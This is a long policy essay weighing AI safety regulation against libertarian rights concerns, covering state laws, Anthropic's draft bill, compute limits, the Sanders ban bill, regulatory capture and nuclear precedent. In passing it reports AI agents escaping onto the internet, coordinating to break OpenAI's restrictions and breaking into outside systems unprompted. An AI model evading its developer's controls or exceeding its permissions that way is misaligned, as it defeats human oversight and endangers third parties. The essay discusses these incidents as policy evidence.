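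Governments have less obligation to compensate owners when a rule prevents harm to their neighbours. Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a fungus harmful to nearby apple orchards, and in 1928 the Supreme Court upheld the order without making the state pay for the lost trees. Even Richard Epstein, a libertarian law professor who thinks most regulation that lowers property values requires compensation, makes an exception for rules that stop owners from wrongly harming others. A developer would therefore have a weak claim to compensation for leaving a dangerous model unused, but a strong claim if officials destroyed a harmless model by mistake.

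### Montana's right to compute

Some opponents of AI regulation want more protection than the Constitution gives. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires state and local restrictions on privately owning or lawfully using computers to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. Courts normally apply a standard like this to limits on speech rather than to limits on ordinary property such as vehicles.

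This puts the burden of proof on the government, as libertarians want. But the act still allows AI regulation. It names several interests that can justify a restriction, including preventing fraud and data-centre nuisances, and it requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to have a risk management policy. Preventing mass death would surely count as a compelling interest too. It would be harder to show that a restriction is "demonstrably necessary", because the evidence for an AI catastrophe consists largely of small incidents and forecasts. A court could read the phrase as requiring proof that a disaster will happen, which would make prevention nearly impossible, or as requiring good evidence of a serious risk.

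A federal AI law would override Montana's act wherever the two conflicted. The act is more useful as a standard that libertarians wrote themselves and can apply to actual proposals.

| Rule | What it does | Main concern about rights |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidelines | Recommend good practice | Almost none |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Forced speech |
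| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits | Access to private records |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Lets a court block a model over an imminent catastrophe | How to define "imminent" |
| Licensing | Forbids release without official permission | Delay and official discretion |
| Monitoring of computing power | Shows officials who could train a large model | Privacy |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaws whole classes of system | Vague crimes |

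### Published plans, incident reports and audits

The mildest proposal is the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in Congress that would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for using AI agents safely. The guidelines would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams, so the bill would restrict nobody and do little about a developer that ignored them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

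These laws pass most of the tests easily. They leave students and small companies alone, and they don't stop anyone from building or releasing a model. California defines a catastrophe numerically, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies may black out trade secrets in what they publish. Courts shouldn't help two people hide a danger from a third, so it is reasonable to protect whistleblowers even when that interferes with confidentiality agreements a strict libertarian might want to enforce.

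The most plausible constitutional objection to SB 53 is that it forces companies to publish their safety plans. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part of another California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because it forced them to take positions on contested questions. Courts are more lenient when companies must disclose plain facts, such as what is in a medicine. A safety plan falls between the two, since it describes a company's tests but also its opinion about what is dangerous. SB 53 lets the company form that opinion itself, so the objection is fairly weak.

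The laws are weak mainly because they require so little. A developer can comply by publishing a poor plan and following it, and a $1 million fine is one two-millionth of a $2 trillion company's value.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit is more intrusive than a published plan because the auditor has to see private records. But public companies already accept yearly audits of their accounts, even though investors can choose not to buy their shares. People exposed to an AI catastrophe have no such choice, so the case for auditing AI developers is stronger.

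An audit raises a property problem if its findings reveal trade secrets. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that Massachusetts could not make tobacco companies hand over their secret ingredient lists for possible publication without paying for them. An AI law can avoid this problem by making the auditor's conclusion about safety public and keeping the company's methods confidential.

### Going to court to block a model

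A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026 would go further by letting the government block a model. Its threshold resembles California's. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports the same threshold. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

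Under the procedure described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. A developer may pay its own evaluator if the fee doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. But the government can't then block the model without convincing a judge in Washington, DC, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

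This design is careful about civil liberties. It names the harms, sets a number and requires the government to prove its case to someone neutral. The Supreme Court imposed similar requirements in 1965 on states that censored films. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court and carry the burden of proof.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates complained angrily that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argues that it could prevent stronger laws later. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws.

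Much of this dispute is about the word "imminent". Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of helping someone kill a million people in the next five years. That is 10,000 expected deaths, but a judge might well not consider the danger imminent. A model that was almost certain to injure 51 people next week would meet the test. A court order against release or use may also come too late if a system escapes during training. Libertarians favor requiring imminence because it stops officials from acting on remote fears, but for AI it would exclude many of the dangers that justify having a law. Requiring that a danger be "serious and well evidenced" would protect developers nearly as well, as long as a judge still had to apply the test.

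### Licences and limits on computing power

Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission even if nobody has evidence that the model is harmful. Glock told AdamSmithWorks that America already relies too much on advance approval, and that the officials who grant it often can't foresee the damage. Glock also thought advance approval was poorly suited to medicines, because a drug mainly affects the person who takes it. By that reasoning, AI licences are easier to defend than drug licences, since the worst AI harms fall on strangers.

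Licences still give officials the most room for abuse. An agency can delay a critic's model for a year without refusing it, and the delay alone may ruin the company. A licensing law could limit this power by covering only the most capable models, listing the tests in advance, and treating silence after, say, 60 days as approval unless the agency goes to court. But if the tests are poor, a dangerous model would get through at the deadline as easily as a safe one. Licensing is therefore hard to justify before anyone knows how to test for the danger, unless the danger is so great that it is better to block every covered model than to guess which ones are safe.

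To enforce a licence, officials need to know who is training large models. Monitoring computing power makes this possible without reading anyone's files, because frontier training takes an enormous number of chips. California counts a model as a frontier model if its training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose a chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a developer gets 40% of that in practice:

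10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds of work for one chip

That would take about 29,000 chips 100 days, or eight chips nearly 1,000 years. A rule could therefore apply only to owners of, say, 10,000 or more chips, requiring them to register the chips and exempting every hobbyist, university laboratory and ordinary business.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a far lower limit because training methods keep improving. According to Reason magazine's summary of their proposals, governments would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight, make AI research a crime and destroy rogue data centres, with airstrikes if necessary. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell by two thirds every year, then after about seven and a half years eight chips could do work that now takes 29,000.

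Enforcing a limit that low would require much more intrusive searches. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to scan a house for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana, and a government looking for nine chips in a basement would want to use similar scans. Records held by cloud companies have less protection because customers have shared them with the company. The law could better protect privacy by requiring cloud companies to report only the largest training jobs, giving the customer's name and the amount of computing power but not the data. That works only while dangerous models need huge data centres. If they ever run on a few chips, governments will have to choose between watching everybody and accepting the risk.

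### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the most restrictive AI proposal in Congress. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

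The bill's sponsors argue that AI companies are already losing control of their systems. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complains that frontier AI is less regulated than a food truck. The sponsors say OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their systems outran their safeguards, and that the bill would hold them to this.

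This is a reasonable argument for a law that can stop a company. Companies that volunteered to follow a rule will find it hard to call that rule extreme, but their promises do not justify every clause of this bill.

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, objects that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement" and bans any system with a "precursor" trait, one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The ban covers developing, funding, deploying and possessing such a system. The six listed traits include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Since the sponsors say that today's models have both abilities, Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use.

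The definition of superintelligence has the same fault. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that matches human thinking "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Much current software arguably meets that description. A system as capable as an ordinary office worker is a long way from one that could overthrow a government, which the summary lists as a separate kind of superintelligence.

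Sponsors could rightly reply that a ban has to cover warning signs, because a law that waited for an actual superintelligence would be useless. But the warning signs should be things a developer can measure. A workable definition would be "escapes from a sealed test computer in more than one of 100 attempts." Banning anything that "could lead to" superintelligence would be unworkable, since almost any advance in AI could.

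Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A driver who races through a school zone and kills a child can already go to prison without having meant to hurt anyone, and most libertarians would accept that. But the driver knows what a school zone is, while an engineer can't reasonably judge whether a model is too close to having a trait nobody has defined. So the objection is strong against this bill but would be much weaker against one that punished people for recklessly ignoring a clear limit. Prison would also be easier to defend for executives who hide a failed test than for someone who only possesses a copy of a model.

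The pause is less vulnerable to a property-rights challenge. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. The AI pause has a similar justification, but it would last until a department that does not yet exist finished its rules. A fixed end date that Congress could extend would be fairer and give officials a reason to hurry.

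Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement. It would intrude on far fewer people if it distinguished systems that train their successors without human approval from engineers who use chatbots to fix code.

### When the government asks researchers to stop

Rules on AI research test a liberal's commitment to free inquiry more than rules on products do. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies' unreleased models had been making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei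 (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some officials feared China would steal the work, and that it is unclear whether every company paused.

The NSA disputes reports that it asked labs to slow AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*). In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and had told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They described no immediate threat to the public and announced no pause. But they have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and plan to move their own systems to safer encryption by mid-2027.

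*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care in disclosing a discovery but opposes slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that encryption earns trust by surviving attacks and that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. The argument is persuasive here because the weaknesses already exist. Finding them early gives banks and hospitals time to replace vulnerable encryption, whereas a pause leaves the discovery to whoever doesn't pause.

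This argument is less persuasive for research on training more powerful models, which creates a new danger instead of revealing an old one. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a single 2017 paper made today's language models practical, and that another such advance could let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. It therefore calls for a ban on research into more efficient methods.

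American law has one precedent for forbidding ideas. It treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The precedent shows that courts will sometimes restrict publication when the danger is great enough, but also that such a restriction is hard to maintain. Restricting an AI training method would probably be harder still, because it is useful to far more people than a bomb design. A ban on publishing a specific, tested recipe for a weapon can pass the free-speech test, but a ban on thinking about efficient algorithms almost certainly can't, unless the risk of extinction is so high that it overrides everything else.

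The NSA's reported request also raises a due-process problem, even though it was not an order. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors asking for their "cooperation" in removing certain titles, and a police officer then visited to see what they had done. The Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that this was censorship. Officials may try to persuade people but may not threaten them, and an AI company may find it hard to refuse an agency that also examines its unreleased models. VandeHei reports that these examinations are more thorough than the public knew, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime".

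VandeHei considers the result smart and proactive. It may have been, but outsiders can't tell whether the rejected models were dangerous, what standard the officials used, or whether a company with better connections would have received the same answer. It makes sense to keep an encryption flaw secret until it is fixed, but that doesn't require secrecy about who may block a model and on what grounds. Anthropic's leaked bill would clearly protect civil liberties better than this arrangement, because it would at least put a judge between the company and the government.

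### Dean Ball's case for a narrow law

The policy writer Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, assumes that the state will get involved in AI whatever libertarians want. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he opposes nearly all AI regulation, including laws on algorithmic discrimination, misinformation and job losses. He also opposes pauses and bans on development, and doubts that AI will kill everyone. His one exception is for regulation to address catastrophes that people cause by misusing advanced AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power plants.

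Ball accepts the externality argument for such disasters and adds that defence is one of the main purposes of a state. He also makes a more original, tactical argument that security agencies won't ignore a technology people can use as a weapon, and may try to keep it for themselves once they understand it. He considers a state monopoly on advanced AI the worst outcome because it would be an unprecedented tool of tyranny and would deny everyone else the benefits. He criticises libertarians who respond by denying the danger, since that delays the rules only briefly and leaves others to write them.

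Ball therefore wants the state's role defined narrowly before an emergency, when it might be defined badly. He wants private institutions to check frontier developers while keeping government officials at a distance from them. He borrows the economist Tyler Cowen's phrase "sustainable methods of perpetual interference", by which Cowen means enough control to be useful for safety and to satisfy governments, but not too much.

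Libertarians can object that small government powers tend to grow, and that a law passed to prevent cyberattacks may later cover political speech. They can also fear that AI companies will end up influencing whoever checks them. But refusing to pass a law doesn't stop the government from intervening. If VandeHei's account of the NSA is right, officials were already blocking models without one, much as Ball predicted.

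The harder problem for Ball is that he limits his exception to human misuse, yet in 2026 agents broke into outside systems without being told to. An attack that disables a hospital's computers does the same harm whether a criminal or a runaway agent carries it out, and a developer can test whether a model is capable of such an attack without deciding which kind of attacker is more likely. A law based on that capability would cover both, and Ball could support it without believing that AI will ever want to harm anyone.

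## Could government regulation make the danger worse?

A law can respect everyone's rights and still do more harm than good. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) accepts that AI companies impose large externalities and may be moving too fast, but argues that this isn't enough to justify involving the government. Supporters of regulation also need a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve the companies' incentives. Tabarrok thinks governments don't plan beyond the next election, favour small organised groups and compete with one another for weapons, so putting them in charge could hold back the useful parts of AI and let the most dangerous parts grow.

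### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that both Baptists and bootleggers supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, were glad to lose their legal competitors for a day. The story has become a standard account of the beginnings of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its regulator to its own advantage.

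The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" story to AI in a 2023 essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are companies that want the law to protect them from competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he says those banks have since grown much larger.

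Andreessen has a large financial interest in this argument because his firm invests in AI companies. He and his co-founder Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), a network of political funds that wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. An investor can profit from the absence of a rule just as a bootlegger can profit from a rule. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and R Street, a think tank rather than an investor, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

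A rule could help large companies by costing their smaller competitors a larger share of revenue. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on safety paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company might support the rule even if the paperwork were useless. Exempting small developers, as New York does, removes most of this advantage.

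But a rule that protects large companies doesn't necessarily increase the danger. Dodd-Frank didn't shrink the big banks, but their growth doesn't show that it made another crisis more likely, and regulators also made them hold more capital against losses. If AI companies used the law to keep out competitors, customers would pay more, but the racing models discussed earlier suggest that companies race less recklessly when there are fewer of them. Regulatory capture makes a catastrophe more likely mainly when it produces weak rules that people mistake for protection, or a pause that exempts the leading companies.

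*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, who mainly feared that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems politicians discuss. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of capture. This count doesn't show how much those cases changed any law, but both studies suggest that companies also capture governments to avoid regulation. People who fear capture therefore can't assume that having no law is safe.

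AI money already funds both sides. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost, but to an opponent who also campaigned on AI safety. So money doesn't always buy results in an election that voters are watching, but it may have more influence at an agency that writes technical standards, because hardly anyone outside the industry reads them.

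Groups other than AI companies might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens. These groups would probably want the regulator to block software that competes with them, whether or not it was dangerous. A regulator that could act only against mass-casualty risks would be much less useful to them than one with authority over AI in general.

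### What officials don't know

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Tabarrok uses this exchange to show how easily politicians can treat a warning about extinction as support for concerns they already have.

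Officials who realise how little they know will ask people who know more, most of whom work for the companies the officials regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this dependence makes regulatory capture especially likely in fast-moving industries. Capture can happen without bribery, because an official who has heard only the companies' explanation of a test may sincerely come to believe it is the right one.

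*The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more broadly that regulators can't tell which lines of research threaten humanity, partly because the threats are neither imminent nor probable, and would therefore hold back harmless work. It adds that countries can't verify that others have stopped forbidden research. It proposes subsidising AI that poses no existential threat instead, which it says would also teach people more about the dangers.

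Subsidizing safe research instead has the same problem, because an official who can't identify dangerous research can't identify safe research either. A wrong subsidy does less harm to a researcher's liberty than a wrong ban, but it could pay for the system that people fear.

The chapter also appeared in 2022, before AI agents had broken into anyone's computers. Regulators can now test whether a system escapes from a sealed computer, rather than guess from a research paper whether it might be dangerous. The chapter's argument still applies to laws that sort research by topic, but it is weaker against laws based on measured abilities or on how much computing power a developer uses.

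*John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* makes the economist's broader case against predicting how a technology will change society and regulating it in advance. The case is strong against laws about AI's effects on jobs or culture. Lawfare replies that regulators have long dealt with dangers they couldn't measure exactly, and that only the most radical libertarian would wait for a precise figure before acting against a catastrophe. That seems right, although acting under uncertainty has sometimes gone badly.

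An official test can do more harm than no test if it leads companies to drop their own checks. Suppose a company's checks catch 80% of dangerous models and an official test catches 60%. If the two make unrelated mistakes, together they catch 92%, because the official test catches 60% of the 20% that the company misses. But if the company decides that official approval is enough and drops its own checks, the share caught falls to 60%, and the world is less safe than before the law, even though the official test works fairly well. A legislature can reduce this danger by making approved developers as liable for harm as everyone else, so that passing the test doesn't excuse carelessness.

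In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) would avoid the problem by relying mainly on existing laws, with changes where necessary. Lind regards AI as many different tools, used in fields such as medicine, defence and communications, and thinks a single regime for all of them would be a mistake. Separate rules are sensible for a program that reads X-rays, but a frontier model that can attack computers in all of those industries at once is harder to regulate industry by industry. Most existing laws also apply only after someone has caused harm.

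### Elections and armies

Most victims of a global catastrophe would live outside any one politician's country, and many of the people it deprived of a future would be born after that politician left office. Tabarrok therefore expects governments to ignore the danger, much as they run up debts for later generations and subsidise fossil fuels.

One reader replied that companies hardly seem a better choice, since they care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because doing so would lower the land's sale price. A homeowner repairs an ageing roof for the same reason.

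The comparison works for soil because whoever buys the farm would suffer from the damage. But a share price reflects what the company will earn, and the deaths of strangers lower it only if customers leave or courts make the company pay. A company may plan decades ahead for its own profits and still ignore the main danger.

How much political short-sightedness matters also depends on when the danger arrives. US senators serve six-year terms, so if Paul Christiano is right that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, many of today's senators would still be in office. Tabarrok's argument is much stronger if the danger is 30 years away.

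Governments may also want some dangerous AI for themselves. Tabarrok points out that governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while racing to build nuclear weapons, and he expects the same pattern with AI. Safety rules would slow private companies, but armies would continue to develop autonomous weapons and police forces would adopt AI surveillance. AI could then progress more slowly overall, with the worst uses making up a larger share of that progress.

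This is one of Tabarrok's best arguments, but it is partly an argument for stricter law. Armies will want AI whether or not anyone regulates the companies, so having no law wouldn't stop them. As another reader replied, the way to keep the government from doing the work badly is to bind it by law too. The danger lies in exemptions like the one in the European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. If a law stopped private companies but let a defence ministry hire their engineers and continue in secret, the public would know less about the project and be no safer from a loss of control.

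A government that depends on AI for its power will resist closing this exemption. The White House has shown little interest even in slowing the companies. In a September 2026 post about an "AI Force", quoted by Lind, President Trump promised that the government would "cherish" the industry.

### Who would control the AI that survives?

In September 2026 Matthew Petti argued in Reason that the AI safety movement is making AI less safe. In his view, people who fear superintelligence, including some leaders of AI companies, are pushing to give control of the technology to an "unaccountable monopoly". He argued that a ban on uncontrolled research would leave the public without a clear understanding of what AI can do or the tools to defend itself.

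Petti's evidence includes *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by prominent safety researchers. Even in the happier one, the US government forces all the AI laboratories to merge under the president's control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. The scenario is a forecast rather than a proposed law, but a reader could reasonably be alarmed that even the good outcome concentrates so much power.

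The charge that safety fears make AI less transparent applies to research bans and to private arrangements like the National Security Agency's reported dealings with AI companies, but not to the laws of California and New York, which make developers publish information they could otherwise keep private. The charge about consolidation is also only partly right, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model even without a law, and a race for superintelligence could leave one of them with enormous power.

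Even so, the harm from concentrated power can outweigh a real improvement in safety. Someone might think that, without government intervention, there is a 90% chance that AI kills everyone and a 10% chance that people keep control of it and live freely. They might also think that intervention would give researchers ten more years and raise the chance of keeping control to 20%, but that in 75% of the cases where people keep control, whoever holds power would use the AI to impose a dictatorship. The chance that people live freely would then fall from 10% to 5%.

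chance of a good outcome = chance of keeping control × chance of remaining free

- without intervention: 10% × 100% = 10%
- with intervention: 20% × 25% = 5%

A person who is terrified of AI should still oppose intervention if they believe it would double the chance that humanity survives but halve the chance of a good outcome.

A chance of dictatorship lower than 75% is the change most likely to reverse the result. At 50%, the two options would be equally good, and at 40% intervention would be better, with a 12% chance of a good outcome. Better safety research could also reverse the result, but only if it raised the chance of keeping control above 40%.

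The example assumes that no company would become a dictator if left alone. That is optimistic, since a company that controlled a superintelligence might not need to obey anyone. If 60% of the successes without intervention also ended in dictatorship, the chance of a good outcome would be only 4%, slightly lower than with intervention.

It also treats dictatorship as no better than extinction. If life under dictatorship were worth a third as much as life in freedom, the two options would again be equal, because the 15% chance of dictatorship would count for 5%. People disagree sharply about how bad dictatorship is compared with extinction. One reader of Tabarrok's essay said extinction was preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Another, Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, thinks advanced AI itself makes totalitarianism more likely and supports a pause partly to gain time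 to prevent it.

The same arithmetic shows why optimists and pessimists about AI should want different laws. Suppose a law would halve the chance of disaster, and dictatorship would be as bad as extinction. The law is worth having only if the chance that it leads to dictatorship is below a certain limit, which is higher the more likely disaster is without the law.

| Chance of disaster without the law | Chance of disaster with the law | Highest acceptable chance of dictatorship |
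|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 82% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

People who expect AI to cause disaster can accept a law that is quite likely to end in tyranny, while people who agree with the superforecasters can accept almost no such risk. Richard Ngo, replying to Tabarrok, said that people who put the risk of AI disaster at 10% used to be natural allies of those who put it above 80%. He doubted that the alliance could last, because the regulation that the more worried group wants might lead to totalitarianism, or put AI in the hands of governments that control it less well than companies would.

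The risk of dictatorship depends on what powers the law grants. A duty to publish test results gives officials almost no new power, so even an optimist can support it. An agency that controlled every large data centre would be far more dangerous if the wrong people ran it. Inspecting a few very large data centres would not require the extreme measures Andreessen fears. He thinks stopping the spread of AI would take so much oppression that there would be no society left to protect, which would be a fair worry about a law that required monitoring every home computer.

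### What nuclear regulation did

Nuclear power gives critics of regulation their best historical evidence. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody was injured, and the average nearby resident received less radiation than people normally get from their surroundings in two days. But according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), regulators then issued no licences for new plants for 30 years. The paper estimates that without the accident and the response to it, the United States would have about 200 more reactors, which would have prevented 2.3 million early deaths by replacing coal and gas.

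The estimated number of deaths is probably too high. It is based on the assumptions that reactors would have become about three times as powerful and that nuclear power would supply 94% of American electricity instead of 18%. Utilities had also begun cancelling reactors before the accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the decline in nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), they estimate that the decline left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants, and that the extra air pollution took 318 million years of life, or roughly 800,000 for each missing plant. They warn readers not to take the total literally, and they couldn't estimate how many people the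 missing plants might have harmed in accidents. *The Unseen Fallout* says their pollution figures are on the high side but the basic conclusion is almost certainly right.

Regulation was one of several causes of the fall in nuclear construction. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* says that fear of radiation contributed, along with other factors. Makarin and colleagues describe rules that made building slow and unpredictable. American regulators take six or seven years to approve a nuclear plant, while power companies can build a gas plant in about two. Regulators also often add requirements after construction of a nuclear plant has begun. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion.

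Their most interesting evidence is that after Chernobyl, American coal, oil and gas companies gave more money to politicians, and the recipients became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak much more often against nuclear power, but not about other safety issues. So nuclear power's competitors exploited a real fear, which fits the story of the Baptists and bootleggers. It also supports the warning that groups threatened by AI might try to capture its regulator.

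Opposition to new reactors even made some existing ones more dangerous. Because countries still needed electricity, they kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and older reactors have more accidents. An AI law could have a similar effect if it required years of tests for each new model but exempted all models already in use. Companies would then keep selling an old model with a known flaw because replacing it would take too long.

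The nuclear record is less useful for judging whether to slow AI as a whole. Most of the deaths in these estimates occurred because the usual alternative to a reactor was a power plant that polluted the air. If a law delays a new frontier model, people can keep using the current ones, which do far less damage than coal smoke. The delay may deprive them of cures and other benefits, but that loss would not be a new danger from AI.

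There is also much more evidence that nuclear power is safe than that frontier AI is. Scientific American's *Nuclear power may have saved 1.8 million lives* contrasts the lives nuclear power saved with the small number lost in a catastrophic accident. Regulators who kept treating reactors as a grave threat were ignoring decades of experience, which frontier AI doesn't yet have. Part of the nuclear industry's good record may be due to the regulation that critics blame for its decline.

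### When delay is the aim

Some libertarians want AI regulation because it is slow, and the history of nuclear regulation supports that expectation. If regulators treated frontier models as they treated reactors, each approval would take more than three years, longer than ChatGPT had existed by the start of 2026.

A badly designed delay can waste the time it gains or increase the danger. Suppose the computing power used for the largest models doubles every six months. A law forbids training anything larger for one year, but companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. When the pause ends, the next model can use four times as much computing power as the last one, instead of twice as much. Researchers never study the model in between, which might have shown a fault while people could still correct it. A law could avoid this jump by raising the limit in steps after the pause, or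 by also limiting chip purchases.

The benefit of a pause also depends on its timing. A year's pause in 2013 would have taught researchers little about today's models, because nobody had built them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who replied to Tabarrok, guesses that a one-year pause just as AI reaches human level would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. His reasoning is sound even if the figure is wrong, because researchers learn most about a dangerous system when they can study something close to it. But a government would have to recognise when AI was reaching human level, which again depends on what officials know.

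### Rules that are hard to bend

Kokotajlo says disillusionment about regulatory capture was part of the reason for leaving OpenAI, fearing that complicated testing rules would end up restraining everyone except the large companies that most needed restraint. At a minimum, Kokotajlo would make developers tell the public what their internal systems can do and explain in writing why they believe those systems will behave safely. Outsiders could then criticise a poor explanation even if the regulator had accepted it. A simple pause would be even harder for companies to capture, because they would have fewer details to negotiate.

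Tabarrok answers that even specific rules can end up working against the aims of the people who campaigned for them. American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects. By Tabarrok's account, better-organised interests turned the law to their own purposes, and it now obstructs the fight against climate change because oil and gas projects have exemptions that wind and solar farms lack.

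This is a good reason to distrust AI licences, which would also require permission project by project. But NEPA has always left a lot of room for discretion, because it applies to actions "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", and people can argue in court for years about what is significant. A fixed limit on computing power leaves less to argue about. Lobbyists can still seek exemptions, but they have to do so openly, and journalists can easily understand what they are asking for.

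A person can distrust regulation in general and still support a few targeted rules. Salib (2025) takes this position in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* and is puzzled that writers who think AI could kill millions of people so often oppose the targeted laws that legislators actually propose.

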